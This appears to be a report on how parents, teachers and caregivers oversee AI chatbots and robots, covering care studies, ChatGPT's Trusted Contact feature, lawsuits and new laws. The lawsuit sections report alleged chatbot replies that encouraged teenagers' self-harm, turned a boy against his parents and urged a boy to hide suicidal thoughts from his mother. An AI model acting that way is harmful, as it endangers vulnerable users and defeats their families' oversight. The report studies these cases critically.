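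Students were generally happy for instructors to see which concepts they had found difficult, but one didn't want to reveal how many questions they had asked, in case it seemed like too many. Another wanted immature ideas and wrong guesses to stay private. One warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set teachers and students against each other and make students less willing to use the AI.

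Schools would have to take that warning seriously before adding safety alerts to a dashboard. A pupil may not mind her teacher knowing that she finds fractions hard, but she may stop asking the tutor for help if the same dashboard could get her sent to the principal. Leaving out safety alerts is also risky. The filter in Ma and colleagues' design removes sensitive information before the second AI reads anything. If a pupil told a maths tutor that she was afraid to go home, a filter like this could protect her privacy but also keep her teacher from finding out.

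## Studies of caregivers and chosen contacts of adults

Adults can refuse to be monitored, whereas pupils usually have to accept their school's monitoring. An 80-year-old woman, for example, may let her daughter see what she asks a companion robot, or she may refuse. Her daughter may think refusing is unwise, but adults can generally make unwise decisions if they have capacity, meaning they can understand and weigh the particular decision at the time.

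In people with dementia, the capacity to make decisions can fluctuate. A man may understand in the morning what a robot records, but no longer understand it by evening. He may also be able to decide whether he wants to talk to the robot without understanding who can hear the recordings.

Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025) treated consent as a process when they interviewed Canadians about robots for *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics*. They sent consent forms at least a week ahead, phoned to answer questions, asked people to explain the main points back to them, and checked again at the start of the interview. A family could do something similar with a companion device, and repeat it whenever the device starts reporting something new. This would not work for everyone, and the researchers excluded people with advanced impairment.

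If someone lacks the capacity to make a decision, another person has to make it for them. Salai, Kirton and colleagues (2022) note in *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* that UK law then requires the least restrictive option, and that monitoring at home may restrict a person less than moving into care. This is a good argument when the person would otherwise move into a care home, but a weaker one when a family installs monitoring for someone who was never likely to move.

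Caregivers may also have trouble with their own memory. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025), five of ten caregivers reported cognitive decline, including an 83-year-old who looked after a 67-year-old friend. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), five of nine caregivers did. The same research group ran both studies and recruited mainly in poorer American neighbourhoods, so these shares are not national estimates. Caregivers with cognitive decline might struggle to notice that a chatbot had contradicted what it told someone a week earlier.

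### What older adults keep from their families

Lee and colleagues interviewed ten older adults with self-reported cognitive decline, each with a caregiver, three times over about three weeks. Five of the caregivers were friends or neighbours, three were spouses or partners, one was a grandson and only one was the older adult's child. The older adults mostly organised their own care. They spread small requests among many people and told each helper only what that helper needed to know.

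One 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair needed help dressing every morning. She left her front door unlocked so that neighbours could come in, and kept this from her son. He had a full-time job and three children, and he sometimes got cross with her for not asking him for help. A device that notified him of every visitor would reveal the arrangement. He might find her a safer arrangement, but she would lose control over what he knew.

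Lee and colleagues therefore question the common assumption that caregivers need to see everything. But privacy also had drawbacks. The researchers saw homes so cluttered that walking through them was dangerous, and heard about skipped meals and cancelled medical appointments. None of the caregivers commented on what wasn't getting done. Having someone nearby didn't guarantee that anyone would raise a problem, though the study can't show whether more openness would have helped.

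One wife tactfully supervised her 64-year-old husband's use of technology. He proudly showed the researchers the Siri alarms, calendar entries and dozens of notes he used to manage the home. She turned to the interviewer and mouthed "no", and later whispered that he often missed essentials, which she quietly took care of herself. This let him keep a role that mattered to him, but it took her time and energy. Because she lived with him, she could also see what he had missed, which a daughter in another city could not do.

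### Reactions to an imagined bot

Chang and colleagues asked people about AI that could report on them. They showed short illustrated stories to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. In one story, a son worries about his mother's driving, and a bot in the car mentions two more incidents from the past week. In another, a man who has wandered off before tries to leave, and a bot locks the front door and then messages his wife.

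Many of the healthy participants didn't want this kind of help yet, and some feared that accepting it would make decline more likely. People with memory problems were more willing to accept it. One man said that if he kept making mistakes with money, his children would need to know. But a woman worried the bot could "rat you out" to her children about her driving.

Caregivers generally wanted to control the bot and feared both missing something important and getting too many alerts. One woman said alerts about her husband's driving would stress her, but she also didn't want him to hurt anybody.

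The researchers were surprised that people with memory problems also wanted the bot to speak up for them. One woman suggested including the bot in her legal paperwork while she could still make decisions. A healthy participant gave an example of why someone might need an advocate. Her friend's son and lawyer had changed the friend's will without consulting the friend, who was afraid to object in case she lost her son's love. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a caregiver like the son may lack fitting intentions, so a bot that answered to him would be of little use to her.

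Nobody in the study had lived with such a bot, and each session lasted only about an hour. The older adults with memory problems gave their views in front of their caregivers, so they may have held back. The two groups were not clearly distinct, because seven of the 16 healthy participants also reported memory problems, which they regarded as normal ageing.

### Watching a person through a voice assistant

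Salai and colleagues studied devices that people in the UK already used. They drew on interviews with two family carers and eight professionals who had experience of voice assistants in care, and on group discussions with 24 people, two of whom had dementia.

One carer's Alexa speaker announced when a man with dementia was getting out of bed. Before that, the carer had often found out he was up only after he had urinated on the floor. Alexa also alerted a carer when the front door opened, early enough for the carer to see which way the man had gone and bring him back. Another family used a video device to watch a woman take her tablets, because she had been saying on the phone that she had taken them when she hadn't.

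These alerts are much easier to judge than alerts about conversations, because a door is either open or shut and a carer in the next room can check in seconds. The alerts depend on a working connection, though, and participants said poor Wi-Fi was a common problem.

In all these examples, the carer uses AI to supervise a person rather than supervising what the AI tells that person. A daughter on a video call can see her mother swallow a tablet, but she won't know whether the assistant gave her mother the wrong dose that morning. Salai and colleagues didn't test whether carers notice such mistakes, and neither did Lee and colleagues, who studied how people arrange care, or Chang and colleagues, whose bot was imaginary.

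### Whose views researchers collect

Dosso and colleagues analysed 47 policy documents on social robots published by April 2021. They then interviewed 17 people (two with experience of dementia, nine care partners and six professionals) about what the policies should cover.

Privacy came up in every interview, and seven people mentioned intrusive monitoring. One care partner wanted a firm boundary so that a robot wouldn't see someone in the shower or on the toilet. When asked whether they would recommend a robot to a loved one, 35% of participants said yes, 12% said no and 53% said it depended on the person. Participants wanted people with dementia to help make policy from the beginning, rather than approve it at the end.

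Researchers often hear mainly from caregivers. *Designing socially assistive robots* (2025) drew on interviews with 14 informal carers, two care professionals and one person with dementia. Across this study and the Canadian one, only three of the 34 interviewees had dementia. This imbalance could affect which tools get built, because the caregivers in Chang and colleagues' study wanted control of the bot, while some of the people they cared for feared what it would report.

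An Australian study may help to correct this. In a notice published by Dementia Australia, University of Queensland researchers invite people with dementia, relatives and aged-care staff to discuss technologies such as pet robots. They say not enough is known about how to use them respectfully in residential care.

### Trials of conversational AI in dementia care

There is more evidence on whether the technology helps people than on whether anyone supervises it well. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies of chatbots, voice systems and social robots for people with dementia or milder impairment, and for their caregivers. Eight were randomised trials, including these five:

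| What the trial tested | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| PDC30, an automated programme for caregivers | 274 caregivers in 43 countries | Less depression and burden after a month |
| PIO, a social robot | 66 people with mild to moderate dementia | A gain of 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test |
| Kabochan, a companion robot | 103 residents with dementia | Less caregiver distress at week 16 |
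| A chatbot app | 123 older adults in rural South Korea | Better cognitive performance |
| NAO, a robot that gave memory training | 52 people with Alzheimer's disease | More smiling and laughing, but no cognitive advantage over usual care |

Some of the best evidence comes from the caregiver trial, in which caregivers who used PDC30 scored 0.37 standard deviations lower for depression than those on a waiting list, and 0.34 lower for burden. If the scores were normally distributed, about 64% of the PDC30 group were less depressed than the average caregiver on the waiting list. The difference largely disappeared once the waiting-list group got the programme too, which supports the idea that the programme caused it. But participants knew whether they were using the programme, which may have influenced how they described their mood.

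In that trial, the caregivers were the users. A less depressed caregiver may have more energy to notice what a companion robot says to her husband, but the trial didn't measure that. The review covered cognition, mood, social engagement, caregiver burden and the systems' usability. A robot could do well on all of these regardless of how much a relative listened to its conversations.

In a small Japanese study, the share of staff time spent talking with residents rose from 3.6% to 6.3% two weeks after a robot began leading gymnastics in a nursing home. The increase was not statistically significant. If it was real, it would mean that a robot can improve human supervision by taking over another task.

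Chan and colleagues rated none of the results from the randomised trials at low risk of bias. Only eight of the 40 studies used large language models or other generative AI, and none of the eight was a large enough randomised comparison with usual care. Most of the results therefore concern older systems, many of which followed scripts and were less able to fabricate information.

Newer systems can also hold much longer conversations. In a Canadian study of long-term care, conversations with a scripted virtual companion averaged 2 minutes 48 seconds. After the researchers switched it to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, one lasted almost 54 minutes. The review calls this an 18-fold increase in the average, but its table compares an average with a maximum, so the typical increase was probably smaller. Longer conversations are harder to oversee, because a care worker can overhear a three-minute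 chat while making the bed but can rarely stay for an hour.

### Misunderstandings, wrong answers and lost devices

Speech recognition was the technical problem the reviewed studies reported most consistently. In another Japanese nursing-home study, a system made about 78 errors for every 100 words residents spoke. The residents still talked to the robots for almost 13 minutes on average. A son who sees his mother chatting happily with a robot might assume that it understands her, when it could have missed her telling it that she fell.

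False answers may be harder to notice, especially if the user forgets them before a relative visits. In a study in Peru, seven caregivers preferred a generative chatbot to a scripted one despite concerns about inaccurate information. *Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics* (Morris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for training caregivers that draws its answers from a handbook written by experts, in an attempt to reduce such errors. Its answers scored 87% for correctness. The researchers tested the robot with technically skilled users and dementia-care professionals, but not with family caregivers, who would probably find the remaining errors harder to spot.

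Losing a device can also harm the person who used it. After researchers took the robot away in the Kabochan trial, residents who had lived with it had more severe psychiatric and behavioural symptoms than the comparison group. The evidence is weak because the trial had a high risk of bias and found no significant differences in most other health outcomes. But a family could face the same problem without warning if a robot's maker went out of business.

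Scams are another danger. In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, an agent warns a woman that she is giving her niece unusually large sums. Some participants welcomed help with money, but one man thought the agent should not get involved. The study didn't test whether such warnings work. The trials in the review were not designed to count scams, false statements or shutdowns, so the lack of results is no reason to think that these are rare.

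### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature avoids some of the problems of consent, because the user decides whether anyone should receive alerts and who it should be. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes the steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it.
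3. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests how to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app.

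The message to the trusted contact says in general terms that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in with the user, and links to advice on difficult conversations. It includes nothing the user wrote. Contacts don't need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

The 86-year-old who hid her morning routine from her son could name a neighbour as her contact instead, but only one. She relied on several neighbours for help with dressing, in case one was unavailable. If her contact were away or asleep, the message might go unread for hours. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service.

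Telling users first gives them a chance to call the contact themselves, which may be easier for both people than an unexpected alert. It also gives users time to remove the contact. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether an alert would still go out if they did.

Users get this warning before the human review, so they also see the false alarms that reviewers later dismiss. On the earlier illustrative figures for a lenient detector, 1,089 users would learn that OpenAI might notify their contact, and about 181 contacts would get a message. The other 900 or so users might be reassured that someone would have been told, or might become more careful about what they type.

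Trusted Contact covers only suicide and self-harm, so it would not alert anyone if a chatbot misled a confused man about his medicine or helped him send money to a scammer. He would then still depend on someone like the wife who checked what her husband had missed.

### How well Trusted Contact performs

OpenAI developed the feature with advice from clinicians and the American Psychological Association. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, supports it, arguing that social connection protects people in distress. That is a good reason to think a call from a friend could help, but it is not evidence that the software identifies the right people.

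The announcement includes no figures on how many users have named a contact, how many crises the system detects, how many alerts are false or how often reviewers meet the one-hour target. Common Sense Media tested alerts to parents using teenagers' accounts, so its results can't provide these figures.

As with linked accounts, few people will benefit if few sign up. Adults who do may get a better response than teenagers whose parents are alerted, since adults will presumably pick contacts they expect to be kind and sensible.

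The people who most need someone to be alerted may be the least likely to choose a contact. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, might not have wanted ChatGPT to alert anyone to what she confided in it. If people are invited to choose a contact when they open an account, before any crisis, some who would refuse later might agree.

Testers could measure detection the same way as for alerts to parents. To find out whether alerts help, OpenAI would have to ask real contacts what they did after receiving one, and ask users some weeks later whether they were glad someone had called.

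## Lawsuits, laws and the dispute over who is responsible

When a child comes to harm after months of talking to an AI, people disagree about whether the parents or the company should have prevented it. Lawsuits contain some of the most detailed accounts of what parents knew and tried beforehand. But lawyers write complaints to win, and no jury has tested the allegations in the three best-known cases.

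### Three families who sued

*Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a paper for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, describes the case of J.F., an autistic teenager in Texas. His parents allowed no social media in the house, and they used Apple's controls to limit him to apps with an age rating of 12+ or lower. Character.AI had a 12+ rating in the App Store, so nothing stopped J.F. from downloading it at 15 without his parents' knowledge.

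Within months he had stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun lashing out at his parents. They searched his phone and found nothing. They suspected he was chatting with someone, so they cut his screen time further and asked his therapist to help. Months later they discovered he had been talking to AI characters. His mother sued in December 2024, alleging that the characters encouraged him to hurt himself and suggested that killing his parents would be justified because they limited his phone time. She also alleges that when he planned to show his parents his scars, one character told him they didn't "sound like the type of people to care".

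J.F.'s parents noticed the change in him and guessed roughly what was causing it, but they didn't know which app he was using, so they could only restrict his phone use in general. If the complaint is accurate, the app's characters then used those restrictions to turn him against his parents.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI. According to his mother's complaint, his parents saw him withdraw, took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone after he got into trouble at school. They didn't know how attached he had become to the characters or what they were saying to each other. The conversations allegedly included sexual role play. He found the phone a few days after it was confiscated and wrote to one of the characters shortly before he died.

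Character.AI argued that its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the Setzer case on that ground at that early stage. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle that case and several others, reportedly including J.F.'s. The terms are private, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations are true. Before the settlement, Character.AI had introduced age checks and banned minors from open-ended chats, as the California State Assembly notes.

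Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT had no parental controls then, so his parents couldn't have set limits inside it or received an alert. In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, rising from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April. They allege that the company still never stopped a conversation or notified them.

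ChatGPT also allegedly helped keep the danger hidden. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. ChatGPT later called it "honestly wise" to avoid telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. Parents who can't see a chat depend on signs outside it, so an AI that advises a child to hide those signs makes supervision much harder. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who promoted a bill in response to the case, says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

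OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In its court answer of November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

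Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still persuade a boy not to let his mother find out. The consent rule is less convincing as a form of supervision, because a parent can't refuse consent if nobody asks for it.

The Raine case hasn't reached trial. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with other lawsuits against OpenAI, 13 in all, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August 2026 another judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

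Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. They also criticise the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. If the states prove this, it would be unfair to blame parents for letting their children use ChatGPT, because the parents relied on what the company told them.

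### A download request that a mother refused

Parental controls worked better for Chelsea Redeker, a mother in Virginia. *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026), a personal essay for Newsweek, describes how her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an AI friend while playing a marble game. When she tapped download, the iPad sent a request for approval to her mother's phone. The girl then went upstairs to ask for the app, saying she could talk to it about her day when her mother wasn't around.

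Redeker said no. She explained that the "friend" was a computer made to keep her talking, and that it couldn't hug her or turn up when something went wrong. Then she put the iPads in a closet, and the tantrums lasted about a week.

This control required approval for every download, whereas J.F.'s parents had relied on a rating that somebody else had chosen. A request for approval would have shown them the app's name. They might still have allowed it, since a 12+ rating looks reassuring to a parent who has never heard of Character.AI. Redeker also had a young child who came and asked, and she was at home to answer. A teenager can often avoid the request by opening a chatbot in a web browser.

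Even Redeker doesn't think the controls were enough. She had approved the marble game without knowing it would advertise an AI friend, and she kept finding iPads in bedrooms despite a rule against it. She now runs an online platform that advises parents about technology, so she has a professional interest in the subject, but the story makes neither the controls nor her own first decisions look good.

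### Why these cases can't show how often supervision fails

If the complaint is accurate, J.F.'s case is enough to disprove the claim that children are safe when their parents are strict, attentive and use controls. Cases also show where supervision fails, such as when an age rating is wrong or nobody sends an alert.

Lawsuits can't show how often parents miss dangerous conversations, because families sue only after something terrible has happened. Suppose that parents in one town notice 99 of every 100 dangerous conversations in time, and parents in another notice 50. The lawsuits from both towns would describe only the conversations that parents missed, and would read much the same. Parents also rarely write about their successes, such as declining an app, which are usually too dull to publish.

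Burtell and Thayer cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users of all ages express suicidal intent each week. We can learn almost nothing from thirteen coordinated lawsuits about what happened to the other users, including how many had a relative who noticed.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge when OpenAI should alert parents. Anyone who knows how Adam's story ended would want the company to have alerted his parents after the first few flagged messages. To judge whether that would be a good general rule, researchers would also need to know how many other users had a few messages flagged and were in no danger, and only OpenAI has those records.

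### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies but gives parents no new controls. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit material. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry obtained exemptions, such as for smart speakers and video games.

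AB 1043, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, gives parents a small role. From January 2027, the person setting up a device for a child will enter the child's age, and the operating system or app store will pass an age bracket to the apps. This could switch on protections in many apps at once, but only if the person enters the right age.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety.

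From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must switch on several limits that only a parent can change. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes these:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective safeguards.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
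- Total use of the company's chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the limits stay on. This is sensible because few parents use controls, and a child whose parents do nothing still gets the strictest settings. In ChatGPT's current parental controls, by contrast, quiet hours are off until someone sets them.

Companies must also promote their parental controls and test whether parents and children can find and use them. Parents of children under 16 must be able to turn the chatbot off. Several prohibitions closely match the lawsuits' allegations. For example, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hide their use of it or discouraging them from confiding in an appropriate adult.

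California's law does not always require chatbot companies to tell parents when a child threatens self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. But the statute requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat to notify a linked parent, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

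When a company alerts a parent, it must also tell the child. It may not alert the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, as it might for a teenager with an abusive father. The statute doesn't specify how a company would know about the abuse.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's specific protections for minors. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, but the replacement protections don't start until 1 July. As written, this leaves a six-month gap in 2027 unless another law fills it.

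| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must do | What parents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Have a suicide protocol; give minors reminders; block sexual content | Nothing new |
| California AB 1043 | Starts January 2027 | Pass on and use age brackets | Enter the child's age |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start July 2027 | Set strict defaults; assess risks; respond to crises | Change the defaults; block under-16s; sue over some harms |
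| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | In force | Obtain a parent's consent for under-14s | Give or refuse consent |

Other American states have mostly followed SB 243. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. In October, New York added a law, effective in 2027, that bans chatbots from pretending to be human or building emotional dependency with under-18s. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August. The KIDS Act, which would require parental controls on online platforms and crisis resources in chatbots, had passed only the House.

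Italy's rule lets parents decide at the start but doesn't let them see what happens afterwards. Italy also holds companies responsible. Its data protection authority fined Replika, a companion app, €5 million for letting children under 13 use it without safeguards, according to the California State Assembly.

None of these laws requires parents to supervise. California's gives them powers they may choose to use and makes companies liable for penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and $15,000 for an intentional one.

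### The case for parental authority

Burtell and Thayer argue that parents should decide how their children use AI, and that companies should have to make this possible. One parent may want a chatbot that only teaches maths, while another may be happy for a teenager to ask it about sex and want to be notified only in emergencies. If a company or legislature sets one rule for everyone, it will overrule many parents.

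The proposal has two main parts. Every quarter, companies would publish the risks they have found, their safeguards and how well those safeguards work, including how many dangers the safeguards miss. A child's account would also link to a parent's by default, using age checks in app stores. The parent could choose between weekly summaries and immediate alerts, and could set content limits by typing an instruction in plain English.

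Default linking would strengthen the weakest step in the earlier illustration of how a crisis leads to help. The disclosures would supply most of the figures that OpenAI and Meta haven't published about their alerts. They are the best part of the proposal, and someone who disagrees with the rest could still support them.

The alerts are less well designed. Burtell and Thayer want companies to tell parents when a child uses certain words, such as "depression", "anxiety", "sex" or "murder". A pupil studying *Macbeth* would set off repeated alerts. If a teenager has ten chats a day and one in a hundred contains such a word, the parent gets about three alerts a month, and many parents would stop reading them. The lenient detector described earlier would send one every two years.

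### The case for safer products

When Newsom signed the 2026 bills, he took the opposing view that "parents can't compete." Companies employ engineers to hold children's attention, while a parent has a few minutes in the evening to supervise. The California State Assembly's evidence that few parents use parental controls supports this view. Limits built into the product also protect children whose parents are ill, absent, unable to read English or dangerous to them, and these children are often the most at risk.

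Responsibility usually falls on whoever can prevent a harm most easily. A company can change a chatbot once and stop it from telling millions of children to keep secrets. If the company doesn't, each family has to discover the problem for itself, and the J.F. and Raine complaints suggest that even attentive parents may miss it.

JCOTS recommends rules about design, such as limits on flattery and on features that make a conversation hard to leave. It still wants parental controls, but with the safest settings on by default and parents able to loosen them. It also cites the history of social media, where it found voluntary promises largely ineffective.

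Safer defaults also have drawbacks. Unless a parent steps in, a two-hour limit applies equally to a teenager revising for an exam and one confiding in an AI boyfriend. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it argues for acting anyway because the worst harms are severe, and for reviewing the laws once there is more data. That seems reasonable for a rule against telling children to hide things from their parents, because such a rule would do almost no harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, but the case for strict time limits needs more evidence.

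### Children's privacy and their say

Parents and companies can agree on a system that children would hate. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified but the United States has not, gives children a right to privacy. It also gives them a right to have their views considered in decisions that affect them, with more weight as they mature. On this view, a sixteen-year-old's conversations are mainly their own, and a parent needs a good reason to read them.

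The reasons for this are practical as well as moral. A teenager may use a chatbot to ask whether what happened at a party was rape, or whether to tell a religious family that he is gay. If he expects his parents to read the question, he may not ask it anywhere. School monitoring has already outed pupils, and a default link to a parent could do the same at home.

Burtell and Thayer take nearly the opposite view of who owns the conversations. They argue that parents should be able to recover a child's chat history after the child's death, because it "belongs to the child's family, not the platform". Grieving parents have a powerful claim to know what happened, but a rule about access after death doesn't settle who should read a living child's chats.

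Privacy can't be absolute either. If the complaint is right, Adam Raine wanted somebody to notice, and keeping his conversation confidential would have hidden something that part of him wanted known. As a compromise, SB 1119 requires companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, so a teenager at least knows this before confiding.

Lawmakers can also give young people a say in the rules. JCOTS recommends that Virginia ask young people and youth organisations for their views on its next draft bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to another of California's new laws, which restricts social media for under-16s. According to Lecher, the group warned that the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

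### The case for sharing responsibility

AI companies argue that they and parents should share the work of oversight. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), written by OpenAI's head of global policy, calls for automatic protections for every user aged 13 to 17, independent audits, and tools for parents to guide and limit use. Neither the company nor the parent can do the other's job well, because the company can see a dangerous pattern in a conversation, while the parent knows the child and can sit down next to them.

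O'Leary also warns against losing ChatGPT's benefits for teenagers. Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. She argues that memory of earlier conversations helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns, so switching it off could make teenagers less safe. Her argument is plausible, but also convenient for a company whose product benefits from memory. The nine-in-ten figure doesn't show how many of those teenagers also confide in ChatGPT.

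OpenAI's support for SB 1119 is better evidence of good faith than a promise, because the law exposes the company to penalties and lawsuits. But the legislature narrowed families' right to sue a few days before the bill passed, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Nobody has established whether OpenAI influenced the change. Other businesses were less supportive. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

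Sharing responsibility works only if each side does its part and can tell whether the other has. Parents who link an account may watch less closely because they expect the company to alert them to problems, but some test accounts produced no alerts. The company may in turn point to controls that the parents never set. SB 1119's audits could help, but they don't have to start until 2029, and the public will get only high-level summaries.

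### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Supporters of parental authority expect most parents to use controls if linking were the default, while supporters of safer products expect most to ignore the alerts or click through the settings. California could test this by comparing how many parents change the defaults after July 2027, if companies published the numbers. Companies could also measure whether time limits reduce distress or just send teenagers to another chatbot, and whether teenagers confide less once they know a parent may hear about it.

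Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements. If a trial found that letting parents read every chat made no difference to sixteen-year-olds' safety, some parents would still think they had a right to read them, and many teenagers would still feel wronged. If the trial instead found that it prevented one suicide for every 10,000 families that did it, people would still have to decide whether this justified reading the private thoughts of the other 9,999 teenagers.

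Deciding who is to blame involves both facts and values. A court can settle whether OpenAI's systems flagged 300 of Adam Raine's messages. How much a company owes a child whose parents never knew he was confiding in its product is partly a question of values, and California has begun to answer it by requiring the company to act even when no parent is linked to the child's account.

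## Design studies of tools for parents, teachers and caregivers

A parent who finds every control that California's new law requires might still not know what to say to a child who has told a chatbot about wanting to die. Designers have proposed many ways to help with this harder task but have tested few of them.

In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18 and counted 52 measures for reducing harm, from content filters to lessons about AI. Researchers had evaluated 13 of these, built 14 without evaluating them, designed one without building it, and only proposed the other 24. The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a detector's accuracy, rather than whether children came to less harm. No study tested a safeguard after users had had time to find ways around it. The review covered computing conferences,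 so it leaves out clinical work such as the trial of Parental Vigilant Care.

### Twelve conversations for parents to judge

Many parents have never seen a child's conversation with a chatbot, so Driscoll and colleagues had to give them some examples before asking what they would want to control. They used AI to write short exchanges, each with one message from a child and one reply:

1. One AI agent wrote the child's message, based on an invented child of a particular age. A second agent wrote the chatbot's reply.
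2. A third agent and a similarity score rejected exchanges that were too close to earlier ones. The researchers stopped when a whole batch of 20 contained nothing new, which left 160.
3. They removed near-repeats by hand, leaving 66.
4. Four parents rated each exchange for realism and for how much it would worry them. The researchers kept 15 that seemed realistic and that divided the parents, then dropped three that hadn't worried them.

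A different group of four parents had already compared single exchanges with longer conversations. They took three to five times as long to check the longer ones and had largely the same concerns, so the researchers used single exchanges. As a result, the study couldn't cover conversations that start harmlessly and gradually become concerning.

In one of the final 12 exchanges, a child asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In another, a child wants to get only perfect marks, and in a third, the child writes "I love you." Another 24 parents, with children aged 6 to 18, then went through as many exchanges as they could in 45 minutes. For each one, they said whether it worried them, how they would change the reply, and whether they would want to know about the exchange.

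Present controls, such as blocking the app or setting quiet hours, do not address much of what worried the parents. Twenty of the 24 were concerned about what the child's message might reveal about the child's intentions, however good the reply was. Thirteen thought a reply had missed what the child meant. For example, when a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key, the chatbot refused, citing safety and the law. The child might have been planning a break-in or might have been locked out in the rain, and some parents wanted the chatbot to ask.

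Parents therefore wanted control over individual conversations. Nineteen wanted the chatbot to correct the child's understanding, for instance by explaining that people usually have a reason for locking a door. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or to offer emotional support, 16 wanted it to direct the child to a parent or other help, and 14 wanted it to refuse or leave something out. They also noticed when a refusal gave the child new ideas, such as a reply that advised against getting round a school's internet filter but suggested waiting until the child got home.

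Professionals who work with vulnerable young people gave similar answers. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed replies from real chatbots to 19 practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The practitioners valued replies that asked for context, explained risks and pointed the young person towards someone trustworthy. A refusal can be harmful if it discourages a teenager who was already reluctant to ask for help. The agreement between parents and practitioners is a good reason to build chatbots that ask questions first, though neither study measured what children did next.

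Driscoll and colleagues also found that parents wanted settings that adapt to the child's age and to their own approach. Twenty wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, and many wanted more than one of these. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. Each parent tended to want the same kind of information whatever the exchange was about, but their ideas about the best reply varied between exchanges. A parent could therefore choose an alert setting once, but couldn't write rules in advance for every reply.

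The age differences are tentative, because only four of the parents had a child aged 6 to 8. The researchers chose exchanges that the first group of parents had disagreed about, so the study can't show how often ordinary conversations would worry parents. They didn't ask any children for their views, and nobody used a working tool.

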